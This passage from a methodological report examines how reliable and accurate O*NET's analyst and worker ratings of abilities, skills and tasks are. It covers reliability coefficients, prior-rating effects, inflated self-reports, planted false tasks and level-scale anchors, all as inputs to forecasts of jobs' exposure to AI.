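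| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Selective attention, the ability to concentrate without being distracted, has the lowest reliability on the importance scale. For a single analyst it is 0.17. Spearman-Brown gives (8 × 0.17) / (1 + 7 × 0.17), or 1.36 / 2.19, which is the 0.62 that Burgoyne and Reeder report for eight. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability $r^*$:

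$$k=\frac{r^*(1-r_1)}{r_1(1-r^*)}$$

Ratings of selective attention would need 20 analysts to reach the program's target of 0.80, while ratings of static strength, the ability to lift, push or carry heavy objects, would need only one.

Analysts disagree no more about selective attention than about static strength. The standard error of measurement is 0.13 points for both. Burgoyne and Reeder calculate it by multiplying the standard deviation of the occupations' averages by $\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}(C,8)}$. Dividing the standard error by that factor gives a standard deviation across occupations of about 0.2 points for selective attention and 0.8 to 0.9 for static strength. Nearly every job requires some concentration, whereas some require heavy lifting and many require none. The selective attention ratings are precise, but the ICC is low because occupations differ so little. Near vision probably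 has a low ICC for the same reason.

With a standard error of 0.13, two occupations must differ by about 0.36 points, or 9 points on O*NET's 0-to-100 scale, before the gap is statistically clear. That gap is less than half a standard deviation for static strength but well over one and a half for selective attention. The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster combines the abilities. If the forecaster uses the raw ratings, selective attention adds no more noise than strength. If the forecaster first rescales every ability to have the same variance, as people often do before combining variables, the small differences in selective attention become as large as those in strength, and 38% of the variance in selective attention is noise.

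Ratings tend to be less reliable for the abilities that matter for office work. Of the 52 abilities, O*NET classes 21 as cognitive and 19 as physical or psychomotor (involving strength, coordination or control of movement). Across occupations, the median reliability of a single analyst's importance ratings is 0.56 for cognitive abilities and 0.79 for physical and psychomotor abilities. For eight analysts, the medians are 0.91 and 0.97. The overall median of 0.93 therefore slightly overstates how reliable the importance ratings are for a forecast about language models, which depends mainly on cognitive abilities. Level ratings of cognitive abilities are more reliable, with a single-analyst median of 0.71.

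### Analysts who can see the earlier ratings

All of these reliability figures assume that the eight analysts make independent errors, which has been doubtful since 2012. *O*NET Analyst Occupational Abilities Ratings* (Fleisher and Tsacoumis, 2012) describes a procedure that began with Cycle 12. Analysts rate new occupations in the original way, but when they re-rate an occupation, the process includes its previous ratings. A companion report, *O*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings* (2012), describes the same change for skills. Analysts had rated most occupations at least once by then, so re-rating with previous ratings became the normal procedure.

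Burgoyne and Reeder acknowledge the effect. Agreement was slightly lower in Cycles 23, 25 and 26, which had more new occupations, and they find this reasonable because "analysts did not have prior mean ratings for these occupations". They also suggest that repeat ratings and the revised procedure could explain the high agreement in recent cycles. Cycle 23 had 26 level flags, while Cycles 22 and 24 had none.

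The gap looks larger than "slightly" when the new occupations are separated from the others. Burgoyne and Reeder count 20 new occupations in Cycle 26 but don't list them. The middle digits of O*NET's internal occupation codes appear to show the round of rating, and 21 occupations have the code for a first round. That is one more than their count, but close enough for a comparison. The table shows the median of the occupations' typical standard deviations, using O*NET's figures for abilities and its equivalent figures for 35 skills.

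| Ratings | 57 occupations apparently rated before | 21 apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities, importance | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Abilities, level | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Skills, importance | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Skills, level | 0.46 | 0.71 |

For the level of abilities, 19 of the 21 new occupations have a larger standard deviation than any of the other 57. This difference is barely visible in the reliability coefficients. The median within-occupation coefficient for level is 0.96 among new occupations and 0.99 among the rest, although for a single analyst the medians are 0.75 and 0.93. The only occupation below the 0.80 target is a new one, fishing and hunting workers (0.77 for importance and 0.79 for level). School bus drivers and shuttle drivers, at 0.87, are also among the 21.

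New occupations may be harder to rate. Fishing and hunting, for instance, are quite different kinds of work, and analysts might reasonably disagree about a category that contains both. Special education teachers make a fairer comparison because O*NET divides them by the age of their pupils. The typical standard deviation for ability levels is 0.35 for both middle and secondary school teachers, whose occupations had been rated before, and 0.64 for elementary school teachers, whose occupation appears to be new. Teaching in elementary schools is unlikely to be that much harder to assess, so the earlier ratings are probably responsible for much of the gap. Measuring how much would require an experiment in which some analysts see the earlier ratings and others don't.

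A simple model shows how relying on earlier ratings can raise the reliability coefficients. If one analyst working alone has a reliability of 0.40, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.84. If each analyst instead reports a number halfway between their own judgment and the average from eight earlier analysts, who worked independently, the standard deviation among the analysts halves. That difference is about as large as the one for ability levels in the table. The calculated reliability of the eight-analyst average rises to 0.96.

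Some of this improvement is real, because the new average contains information from 16 people instead of eight. If the job hasn't changed, the new average's true reliability is 0.91. The rest of the improvement appears only because all eight analysts' ratings include the same errors from the earlier average, and the formula counts those shared errors as real differences between occupations.

If the job has changed, the earlier average biases the new one towards the old rating. Suppose the correct rating for an ability has risen from 2 to 4 since the last round. Analysts who give the old average half the weight will report about 3, then 3.5 in the next round if nothing else changes. They may agree closely both times, even though both ratings are too low. A forecaster who compares successive releases to see how technology is changing jobs would find only half of the change the first time.

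Showing each panel the earlier averages nevertheless has considerable advantages. Most of the abilities an occupation needs probably don't change much in a few years, so ignoring earlier analysts' conclusions would be wasteful. The practice also helps keep the scale steady when the panel changes. By 2006, 31 different analysts had taken part, according to the National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), a chapter of its review of O*NET. A consistency coefficient doesn't measure differences in severity, so it wouldn't reveal that one panel scored everything half a point higher than another. Access to the earlier averages should make such jumps smaller, which helps anyone comparing occupations from different cycles.

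Independent ratings are also unlikely to be hopelessly unreliable. For a rough and probably pessimistic estimate, suppose that the whole gap between new and repeat occupations comes from the earlier averages, and that correcting for it would increase the error variance of all 965 ratings in the across-occupation analysis. The error variance would roughly double for importance and quadruple for level. The median reliability for eight analysts would fall from 0.93 to about 0.86 for importance and from 0.95 to about 0.83 for level. Both medians would still meet the program's target, but selective attention would not, because its reliability for importance would fall from 0.62 to about 0.43.

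### Analysts who read the same materials

The analysts who rate a new occupation have the same training and rely on the same written materials. The National Research Council pointed out that they neither observe the work nor interview the people who do it. For ability ratings, a panel of eight psychologists chose which work activities and working conditions were relevant to each ability, and O*NET's contractors then removed the items that workers had rated as less important. The Council warned that analysts might agree so well partly because these simplified materials leave out relevant information.

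The materials also carry over errors from the worker survey. If the workers' average for lifting is half a point too high, all eight analysts start from the inflated figure. The analysts' standard errors and reliability coefficients do not include this uncertainty.

Mistakes of this kind may have reached the published ratings. Reeder and Tsacoumis (2015), in *O*NET Analyst Occupational Ratings*, revised the links between abilities and physically oriented work items after users complained that some occupations' ratings for physical and psychomotor abilities seemed wrong. Analysts have used the new links since Cycle 16, and their ratings of these abilities have since been among their most consistent.

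### Reliability of workers' task ratings

The task ratings that workers supply come with no similar set of coefficients. To justify its sample sizes, O*NET cites Peterson and colleagues (2001), who state that 15 to 30 incumbents typically provide sufficient interrater reliability. That is a general claim about the kinds of measures O*NET uses, and it doesn't show how reliably bookkeeping clerks, for example, distinguish one task from another.

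An across-occupation coefficient can't be calculated for task statements, because each occupation has its own list. O*NET could publish at most a within-occupation coefficient, which measures how consistently workers order the tasks on their own list. A forecaster who gives a clerk's task and a nurse's task the same weight because both average 4.2 assumes that clerks and nurses use the scale in the same way, and no reliability coefficient for task ratings could test that assumption.

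Averaging the ratings of many workers can give a reliable result even when individual reliability is low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 60 workers need an individual reliability of only 0.06 for their average to reach 0.80, and 27 experts need 0.13. Most groups of workers probably reach 0.06, but unequal weighting can remove much of the benefit of a large group. In the shuttle driver example, where 61 answers were about as informative as 11 from a simple random sample, the drivers would need an individual reliability of 0.27.

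Workers can also disagree without any of them being wrong, unlike eight analysts who read the same description. Two clerks may rate the importance of payroll differently because one does it every week for 200 people and the other does it once a month for six. The National Research Council noted this possibility. It makes a low coefficient harder to interpret, because an intraclass correlation treats the whole difference between the clerks as error.

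A forecaster can estimate reliability from the published files in the meantime, at least for occupations with standard errors:

$$\hat r=1-\frac{\text{average of the squared SEMs}}{\text{variance of the task averages}}$$

Bookkeeping clerks' task scores range from 64 to 94 on the website's scale, a spread of 1.2 points on the original scale. If the standard deviation across the 28 tasks is about 0.3 points and the typical standard error is 0.12, the estimated reliability is 0.84. If the standard error is 0.2, it drops to 0.56. This method usually underestimates reliability somewhat, because the standard errors include differences in how high or low workers rate tasks in general, which largely cancel out when the same people rate every task. If estimated reliability is low for many occupations, the differences between importance weights are mostly noise, and the forecaster should check whether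 the results hold when every task counts equally.

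## Choosing between workers and analysts as raters

O*NET's designers originally expected workers to rate everything, including the skills and abilities that analysts rate today. But workers were hard to reach. According to the National Research Council, the field test of the prototype in the 1990s started with 1,054 eligible workplaces, and only 181 of them handed out the questionnaires. Graduate students trained as analysts rated all 1,122 occupations. When regular data collection began, analysts rated abilities, and in 2006 they took over skills as well. O*NET then dropped the skills questionnaire from its worker survey (*O*NET Justification Appendices*). By June 2010, analysts had rated all 35 skills for 831 occupations (Tsacoumis, Willison and Wasko, 2010).

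There is a reasonable case for having analysts rate skills and abilities while workers provide most other ratings, but there is less evidence for it than O*NET's long use of this arrangement might suggest.

### The arguments for each group

Workers know things about a job that written descriptions leave out, such as how often a bookkeeper has to chase colleagues for missing receipts. In a 2009 paper for the Council's review, Handel argued that workers know their own jobs best. He blamed the questionnaires for any trouble workers had, and wanted O*NET to replace its level scales with specific questions that were easier to understand.

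Pretests support part of his complaint, because some workers found the anchor points on the level scales unfamiliar or distracting. In the version the Council reviewed, the anchors on the scale for identifying objects, actions and events were testing an automobile transmission at level 2, judging the acceptability of food products at level 4, and determining how a virus reacts to a new drug at level 6. It isn't obvious where on that scale a bookkeeper should rate the work of spotting a duplicate invoice. O*NET still relies on workers to rate the level of work activities.

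The Council also noticed that O*NET asks what level someone needs "to perform" the job without saying how well. One clerk might rate the minimum needed to stay employed, while another rates the standard she sets herself. Eight analysts can agree on one meaning in training, but training thousands of survey respondents is impractical.

Analysts rate dozens of occupations on the same scale, so they can compare the mathematics a bookkeeper needs with the mathematics an actuary needs. Most bookkeepers have no reason to know enough about an actuary's work to make that comparison. Suzanne Tsacoumis, who has worked on the analyst ratings since their early years, told the Council that analysts "understand the ability and skill constructs better than incumbents" (the workers in the occupation). But she thought workers were the best source on tasks, work activities and working conditions.

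Analysts also have less reason than workers to exaggerate. A clerk who says her job takes excellent judgment is implying that she has it. Even without vanity, someone who considers only one job may find that every trait looks important. Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* to explain why supervisors might give better ratings than workers.

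The industrial psychologist R. J. Harvey objected to both groups. He told the Council that analysts lack firsthand experience of the occupations, and that workers "arguably represent among the least-credible sources" of such ratings. The Council called the choice controversial and found O*NET's reasoning inconsistent. It asked why workers still rated work styles such as dependability if analysts are better at abstract traits, and why workers rate the seriousness of a mistake in their own job if the worry is that they inflate their ratings. O*NET has since stopped using workers' ratings for work styles, but it still uses them for working conditions.

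### Reliability of workers and analysts

The largest body of evidence on workers and analysts as raters concerns reliability. In *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, Dierdorff and Wilson (2003) pooled 299 estimates from 46 studies. Of these, 214 measured consistency between raters, and the rest measured whether the same rater gave the same answers twice. Dierdorff and Wilson separated ratings of specific tasks from ratings of general work activities, and also separated ratings by incumbents, analysts and "technical experts" (supervisors, trainers and managers).

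The studies used very different numbers of raters and items, so Dierdorff and Wilson recalculated the results with the Spearman-Brown formula as if every study had used the same numbers. The table gives their averages for consistency between raters. The corrected columns assume a 100-item questionnaire.

| Ratings | Estimates | Before correction | 5 raters | 15 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
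| **Tasks, all** | 119 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Incumbents | 100 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Analysts | 10 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Technical experts | 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Importance scales | 11 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Difficulty scales | 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Frequency scales | 10 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Time-spent scales | 23 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
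| **Work activities, all** | 95 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Incumbents | 7 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Analysts | 86 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

With five raters in each group, analysts are much more reliable than incumbents on tasks, at 0.76 against 0.39. Incumbents look more reliable before correction, but the average sample for tasks was about 244 for each incumbent estimate and 16 for each analyst estimate. For work activities, the analysts' lead is smaller with five raters and disappears with 25. With 200 items instead of 100, 25 incumbents are more reliable than 25 analysts, at 0.66 against 0.59. The abstract's statement that incumbents "displayed the lowest reliabilities" is therefore too broad.

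The corrected figures need some caution, partly because only 10 estimates cover analysts rating tasks. The corrected average for all tasks is lower than the separate averages for incumbents, analysts and experts, so either the table contains an error or the rows cover different sets of studies. The correction for the number of items also suits O*NET poorly. Adding up the answers to a longer questionnaire gives a more reliable total, but O*NET publishes each item separately. The comparison between groups is probably more trustworthy than any single number.

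O*NET uses more workers than analysts. Applying Spearman-Brown to the table's figures for tasks gives a reliability of about 0.79 for 60 workers, 0.81 for 27 technical experts and 0.84 for eight analysts. These differences are small given the quality of the data, so O*NET loses little reliability by asking workers about tasks, provided that enough of them answer. If their answers were weighted as unequally as the shuttle drivers', the workers' figure would be only about 0.5. For work activities, reliability is roughly 0.5 with 20 workers and a little over 0.4 with eight analysts.

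Reliability also depends on the type of scale. With 25 raters, it is 0.70 for task importance but only 0.49 for frequency. This is a problem for forecasts that use frequency ratings to estimate working time, because frequency is more closely related to working time than importance is.

Dierdorff and Wilson left out ratings of knowledge, skills and abilities, so their results can't show whether O*NET was right to move those ratings to analysts. Reliability coefficients also can't show that workers inflate their answers, though the Council cites Dierdorff and Wilson on that point.

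Another meta-analysis, of 91 published coefficients, does include ratings of personal attributes. The coefficients average 0.59 overall and 0.76 for experienced analysts. Analysts who had contact with the job averaged 0.87, while those who worked from job descriptions averaged 0.71. Contact with the job made no significant difference for other raters, such as students.

O*NET's analysts work from written material, so 0.71 is the relevant reliability figure. It may still be too high, because attributes averaged only 0.49 across all raters. Burgoyne and Reeder reported a median reliability of 0.93 for eight analysts rating the importance of abilities, which implies about 0.62 for one analyst.

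Sending analysts to workplaces would probably do little for the reliability of O*NET's averages. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging eight analysts' ratings raises reliability from 0.71 to 0.95 without visits, and from 0.87 to 0.98 with them. A better reason for visits is that they might correct mistakes all eight analysts share. But analysts who watch the same few bookkeepers may agree closely about an unusual office, which could account for some of the 0.87.

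The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about tasks. In the second, tasks had the lowest average reliability, at 0.29, compared with 0.62 for behavior, whereas Dierdorff and Wilson report higher reliability for tasks than for work activities. The number of raters may explain this, since in Dierdorff and Wilson's corrected figures for five raters, tasks are also less reliable than activities, at 0.31 against 0.38. Workers can give good task ratings in a large group but not when there are only a few of them.

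The choice of rater may matter less than the type of item being rated. *Exploring Factors that Influence Work Analysis Data* (DuVernet, Dierdorff and Wilson, 2015) pooled results from 205 articles and examined 19 features of how researchers collect such data. The type of item, the collection method, the rating scale and the purpose of the exercise all had strong associations with the results, while the source of the ratings had fewer.

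### Comparing both groups on O*NET's skills

The most direct evidence on the switch comes from *A Comparison of Incumbent and Analyst Ratings of O*NET Skills* (Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge, 2006). Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge compared workers' and analysts' skill ratings across a large sample of occupations and concluded that the ratings were "very similar". Both worked for the Human Resources Research Organization, the contractor that produces the analyst ratings, so they had a stake in the result.

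The Council, however, reports that workers in the same study gave higher average ratings than analysts and agreed less with one another, and that both differences were statistically significant. Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge thought the differences too small to matter in practice and recommended choosing between the groups on other grounds. O*NET chose analysts for practical reasons "such as cost", but it didn't publish a cost comparison.

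Whether two sets of ratings count as similar depends on the use. For one skill rated in several occupations, the average squared difference between analysts' ratings $a$ and workers' ratings $b$ has three parts:

$$\overline{(a-b)^2}=(\bar a-\bar b)^2+(s_a-s_b)^2+2s_as_b(1-r)$$

The first part comes from a difference in average level. The second comes from a difference in spread, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations across occupations. The third comes from imperfect correlation $r$, which includes any disagreement about the order of the occupations.

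Suppose analysts rate a skill 2, 3 and 4 in three occupations, and workers rate it 3, 3.5 and 4. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, but their average squared difference is 0.42, of which 0.25 comes from the difference in average rating and 0.17 from the difference in spread. Either set can be used to rank the occupations, but the choice affects how far apart they appear, because the gap between the lowest and highest is two points in the analysts' ratings and one point in the workers'.

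This pattern is plausible for real ratings, because a worker inclined to exaggerate has more room to raise a 2 than a 4.5 on a five-point scale. Exaggeration would then raise average ratings and narrow the differences between occupations.

If workers rated everything higher than analysts by the same amount, most exposure scores would barely change. For example, if an occupation has one ability that is fully exposed to AI, with an importance of 4, and one that is not exposed, with an importance of 2, its score is 4/6, or 67%. Adding half a point to both ratings gives 4.5/7, or 64%. A uniform increase is more likely to distort the results when a forecaster uses a cutoff, such as counting every skill rated 3 or above.

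Comparisons over time are riskier still. A study of how skill requirements changed between 2005 and 2010 could easily compare workers' ratings from the earlier release with analysts' ratings from the later one. If the workers' average was higher, skill would appear to fall even if the work hadn't changed. As long as the correlations are high, "very similar" is probably a fair description of the two sets of ratings for someone ranking occupations within one release, but someone measuring change needs closer agreement, because a small difference in their averages can be as large as the trend.

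Other studies also found that workers give high ratings. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* compares O*NET's direct ratings of broad activities with scores that researchers built up from more specific items. Workers tended to give higher ratings than analysts. The paper criticizes O*NET for planning to depend on unverified ratings from fairly small samples of volunteers, and warns that these ratings might not be comparable with the analysts' ratings already in the database.

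Hollander (2001), in *O\*NET or NOT?*, asked 53 incumbents in two occupations to rate O\*NET's ability items. The incumbents gave lenient ratings, and their knowledge of the job gave them little advantage over laypeople. The study is a small master's thesis chaired by Harvey, but it covers abilities, which Dierdorff and Wilson's much larger collection does not.

### A field experiment on inflated ratings

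When workers give higher ratings than analysts, they may be exaggerating, or they may know about demands that analysts miss. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, tried to isolate exaggeration by changing two words in a questionnaire.

Researchers surveyed office clerks at a large public organization and analyzed the answers of 431. The questionnaire had 80 statements covering 12 parts of the job, such as filing and record keeping. The researchers randomly gave about half the clerks ordinary task statements, such as "prepare minutes of meetings, conferences, and similar events". The rest received the same statements with "ability to" in front. Clerks marked which statements were part of their job, then rated those for frequency, importance and whether a new employee needed them on arrival.

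Clerks accepted more ability statements than matching tasks in 11 of the 12 parts of the job. On average they accepted 0.8 more per part, or about half a standard deviation. The gap was largest for teamwork, where they accepted 8.0 of 10 ability statements and 5.2 of the matching tasks. There was hardly any gap for managing computer systems.

The average ratings didn't show this inflation. Mean frequency was 0.17 points lower for abilities on a four-point scale, and mean importance was lower or about the same. Morgeson and colleagues attribute this to the marginal statements that clerks added. Suppose a clerk accepts three tasks and rates each 3 for importance. With the ability wording, she accepts the same three and two marginal ones, which she rates 2. The total rises from 9 to 13, but the mean falls from 3 to 2.6.

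If respondents to O*NET's survey tend to claim extra tasks, that would raise relevance scores and might lower average importance. For bookkeeping clerks, relevance decides whether a task is core, because even their lowest importance score, 64, corresponds to 3.56 on the original scale, above the minimum of 3. A forecaster checking for inflated ratings should therefore look at relevance first.

The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from 14 fictitious statements, including one about using a computer for "fundamental analysis", which nobody at the organization did. Clerks accepted an average of 1.0 of the statements when they appeared as tasks and 2.0 when they appeared as abilities. Clerks' inside knowledge of the job cannot explain that difference, although carelessness may explain why they accepted any of the statements. One in 14 is about 7%, so a fictitious O*NET task accepted at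 the same rate would fall well below the 25% relevance that O*NET requires.

The clerks also gave broad statements higher ratings. They rated 12 "competencies", each a single sentence combining all the statements for one part of the job, and on average gave these 0.21 points more for frequency and 0.13 more for importance than the separate tasks. O*NET's 41 generalized work activities are similarly broad, so workers may overrate them somewhat compared with tasks. However, the experiment didn't test O*NET's items, and the effect on importance was small.

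Morgeson and colleagues repeated part of the study with 36 supervisors and 12 trained analysts. Only five of 60 comparisons between the two wordings were significant, with no consistent direction, and the average difference was close to zero. This supports the idea that people exaggerate mainly about their own jobs. But the sample had only a 53% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in any one comparison, and the effects the researchers had found among clerks were about that size. Three-quarters of the group were supervisors, so the result is rather weak evidence about analysts.

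Some of the clerks' answers could also have an innocent explanation, since a clerk might need the ability to write an original letter but hardly ever write one. The researchers tried to prevent this from affecting the answers by asking how often the job typically required each ability. They also admit that they had no true score to compare with the answers to the ordinary statements.

The setting was otherwise fairly similar to O*NET's survey. The clerks knew that the organization was only updating information for job-related examinations, so they had little to gain from exaggerating, as is true of O*NET's respondents. Clerical work is also easy for colleagues to observe. Morgeson and colleagues expect more inflation in complex jobs, where outsiders can't check the ratings as easily, and for ability statements more abstract than the ones they used. If they are right, letting workers rate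 O*NET's abilities would make professional jobs look too demanding relative to clerical ones, which could distort a ranking of occupations.

Supervisors may be a good compromise, since they see the work and aren't rating themselves. Weekley and colleagues had 1,533 workers and supervisors rate the importance of personality traits, most of them from O*NET's work styles. In three of four job families, importance ratings correlated at about 0.5 with how well the traits predicted performance, but there was no relationship for sales professionals. Supervisors' ratings matched the traits' predictive value better than workers' ratings did, while longer experience in the job made no consistent difference.

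The supervisors' advantage may be partly circular, because supervisors also provided the performance scores. Supervisors who value initiative will probably rate it as important and give better reviews to people who show it. Each correlation was also based on only 16 to 21 traits. O*NET doesn't survey supervisors as a separate group, although some of its occupation experts are supervisors.

### Matching raters to items

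The best rule is to ask workers about what they do and can observe, and analysts about abstract requirements that must be compared across occupations. Weekley and colleagues mention an experiment by Richman and Quinones (1996) in which people who had done the work rated task frequency more accurately than observers did. That result fits the rule, as does the contrast between task and ability statements in Morgeson and colleagues' experiment. The table applies the rule to O*NET's main types of rating.

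| Type of rating | Better raters | O*NET's usual raters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task relevance and frequency | Workers | Workers or occupation experts | Claims to marginal tasks; frequency is less reliable than importance |
| Task importance | Workers or occupation experts | Workers or occupation experts | Needs many raters |
| Importance of work activities | Workers | Workers or occupation experts | Broad wording may raise ratings |
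| Level of work activities | Analysts who have seen the work | Workers or occupation experts | Anchor points from unfamiliar jobs |
| Skills and abilities | Analysts, preferably after contact with the job | Analysts using written material | Mistakes and gaps in the material |
| Seriousness of mistakes and similar conditions | Workers, with a check by supervisors or analysts | Workers or occupation experts | Reason to exaggerate |

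O*NET mostly follows the rule. The clearest exception is its level ratings for work activities, which require workers to compare their jobs with others they may know nothing about. The evidence for using analysts instead is indirect, since Dierdorff and Wilson's figures show no reliability advantage for analysts on work activities at O*NET's usual sample sizes. Forecasters who can choose should still prefer importance ratings to level ratings for these activities.

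Workers are the right source for task-based forecasts, and replacing them with eight analysts reading job descriptions would be a mistake. Workers' reports are weakest on which tasks belong to the job. Eloundou and colleagues' double weight for core tasks depends heavily on whether workers say they do a task, which is where Morgeson and colleagues found inflation. The inflation was much smaller for items worded as tasks, so the finding probably doesn't justify rejecting the weights, but it is a reason to repeat the forecast with a stricter cutoff for core tasks, perhaps 75% relevance instead of 67%, and check whether the ranking of occupations changes.

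Analysts are the better raters for ability-based forecasts, particularly when the forecasts compare office jobs with manual ones. Felten and colleagues' index depends on judgments such as whether oral comprehension matters more to a nurse than to a carpenter, which neither the nurse nor the carpenter is well placed to make. The drawback is that nobody who does the job has checked the analysts' ratings.

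Analysts do not provide a fully independent second opinion, because their materials draw on the worker survey. If a task-based index and an ability-based index both rank bookkeepers near the top, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the analysts had observed bookkeepers directly.

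## Testing whether the ratings are accurate

If bookkeeping clerks all overrate the importance of typewriters, their ratings will agree closely and still be wrong, so finding the error requires information beyond the ratings. Researchers have planted false tasks in questionnaires, asked the same question in different ways, and compared the answers with wages, test results and other surveys. Importance ratings do reasonably well on the few checks that apply to them. O*NET's level ratings do worse, mainly because it is unclear what each number on the scale means.

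### How raters come to share a mistake

The industrial psychologists Frederick Morgeson and Michael Campion published a widely used list of 16 possible sources of error, divided into four groups, in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (1997). The table adds an invented example of each group, from a task questionnaire for bookkeeping clerks.

| Group | Sources of error | Example |
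|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Conformity, shifts to extreme views in groups, loss of effort | Clerks fill in the questionnaire together and copy the senior clerk's rating for reconciling accounts |
| Self-presentation | Impression management, social desirability, playing the good participant | A clerk claims to analyze budgets because it sounds better than filing |
| Limits on processing information | Overload, rules of thumb, categorization | A clerk rates what bookkeepers in general do instead of recalling her own month |
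| Biases in processing information | Carelessness, irrelevant or inadequate information, order and contrast effects, halo, leniency or severity, effects of the method | A clerk who is proud of the payroll gives high ratings to everything connected with it |

Only some of these errors shrink when more people answer. Careless answers differ from one clerk to the next, so they largely average out in importance ratings. They don't average out in relevance, because random ticks raise the relevance figure for a task that few clerks do and lower it for one that nearly all do. Social desirability pushes most people in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove it. Conformity is worse, because it reduces the standard error without adding information.

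The classification shows which errors could occur, but not how often they do. Morgeson and colleagues found more exaggeration about abilities than about tasks, but their experiment tested only self-presentation. Ability ratings may also be more prone to the cognitive errors, because they seem to require more abstract inferences.

### Planting tasks that nobody does

Researchers can check the accuracy of task ratings by including false tasks in the survey, since they know that no one in the job does them. In *Assessing the Validity of Job Ratings* (1995), Pine gave 177 state correctional officers a list of 68 tasks, five of which were not part of the job. About 45% of the officers claimed to do at least one of the five.

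The acceptance rate for any single false task is much lower than the share of officers who accepted at least one. If the false claims were independent, about 11% of officers accepted each false task. The average would be 9% if nobody accepted more than one, which is the minimum possible, and higher if the same careless officers accepted several. The office clerks in the inflation experiment accepted about 7% of the false statements worded as tasks.

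These rates allow a rough correction to O*NET's relevance scores. Suppose a proportion $p$ of workers really do a task, and a proportion $c$ of the others wrongly claim it. The reported relevance $R$ and the true proportion are then:

$$R=p+(1-p)\,c \qquad\qquad p=\frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

If 7% to 11% of workers who don't do a task say they do, a reported relevance of 67%, the minimum for a core task, corresponds to a true figure of 63% to 65%. A reported 25%, the minimum for staying on the list, corresponds to 16% to 19%. A task that nobody does would score 7% to 11% and drop off the list. False claims therefore matter little for core tasks and more for rare ones. Rare tasks count as much as any other in Handa and colleagues' fraction of tasks that appear in AI conversations. The correction may be too small for tasks that belong to a neighboring job, since a clerk could easily claim a task she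 sees a colleague do every day.

O*NET's contractors screen the task questionnaires for unusual answers. According to *A Database for a Changing Economy* (Tippins and Hilton, 2010), the full report of the National Research Council's review, the screen identifies people who call fewer than half of the tasks relevant and rate fewer than a third of them 3 or higher. This probably removes some people whose employer put them in the wrong occupation. But a clerk who ticks every task would pass, so the screen is likely to raise relevance scores slightly.

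It isn't clear that screening for overclaiming would improve the ratings much. In *Evaluation of an index to detect inaccurate respondents to a task analysis*, Veres scored 254 mental health workers, 102 clerical workers and 118 police corporals on how far they rated irrelevant tasks as important, then checked whether high scorers also made mistakes on the real tasks. Among the mental health workers, high and low scorers differed in interrater reliability on one of two response scales. That is weak evidence for discarding anyone's answers, and Weekley and colleagues found that removing outliers made no difference to the accuracy of the importance ratings in their study. Planted false tasks seem more useful for estimating $c$ than for picking out bad respondents. O*NET could estimate $c$ for each occupation by adding two or three of them to every task list, at almost no cost.

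### Accuracy or useful consequences

Unlike false tasks, most real items have no known correct answer. For example, no one has a correct value for the importance of payroll to compare with the clerks' average rating. Psychologists disagree about what to do in that situation.

Sanchez and Levine (2000) propose judging ratings by the consequences of using them. They argue that a job has no true score to discover, and that supposed tests of accuracy usually compare one group's opinions with another's. If two sets of ratings would lead an employer to choose the same hiring test, the differences between them don't matter for that purpose.

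Harvey and Wilson (2000) insist that ratings must describe something real that an outsider can verify. For example, anyone can watch a clerk and count how often the clerk reconciles accounts. They argue that a false description of a job remains false even if it leads to a good decision, and that ratings of traits nobody can observe are suspect.

Forecasters need to apply Harvey and Wilson's standard to whatever they treat as fact, such as whether workers do a task and how much time they spend on it. The consequences of a forecast take years to appear and depend on much besides the ratings. A forecaster might overestimate how much typing bookkeeping clerks do and underestimate how well AI handles accounts, yet predict bookkeeping employment correctly because the two errors offset each other. The forecast would pass a test of consequences, but the same ratings could produce a badly wrong forecast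 for another occupation.

Sanchez and Levine's approach is still useful for deciding how much accuracy is enough. Suppose the 28 bookkeeping tasks have an average importance of 80 on the website's scale, or 4.2 out of 5, and the true importance of using calculators and typewriters is 2 instead of the published 4.48. If that task is exposed to AI, along with half of the remaining weight, correcting the error lowers the occupation's importance-weighted exposure score from 51.9% to 50.9%. A difference of one percentage point would change few forecasts. A similar mistake about frequency could distort them far more. If clerks reported doing a task hourly but actually did it weekly, a forecaster who converts "hourly" to eight times a day and "weekly" to once every five working days would give the task 40 times too much weight.

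Neither standard is easy to apply to the level of oral comprehension an occupation needs. Nobody can observe that level directly, and its effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster combines it with 51 other abilities.

### What a level rating means

Each O*NET level scale runs from 1 to 7, with examples as anchors for some of the numbers. In the version the Council reviewed, some anchors were everyday tasks, but many came from occupations unfamiliar to most of the workers answering.

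| Scale | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-hand steadiness | Light a candle | Thread a needle | Cut facets on a diamond |
| Speaking | Explain tourist attractions | Interview job applicants | Argue a case before the Supreme Court |
| Systems evaluation | Work out why a coworker finished late | Understand why a client is unhappy with a product | Evaluate a computer system's performance |

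Tippins and Hilton's main criticism is that the anchors mix up difficulty with subject matter. The highest anchor for reading comprehension was reading a journal article about surgical procedures, which a surgeon might find easy and a Nobel laureate in literature might not understand. A lower anchor was reading step-by-step instructions for a form, which can be very hard if the form is for the alternative minimum tax. The panel also couldn't see why evaluating a computer system requires more systems evaluation than understanding an unhappy client.

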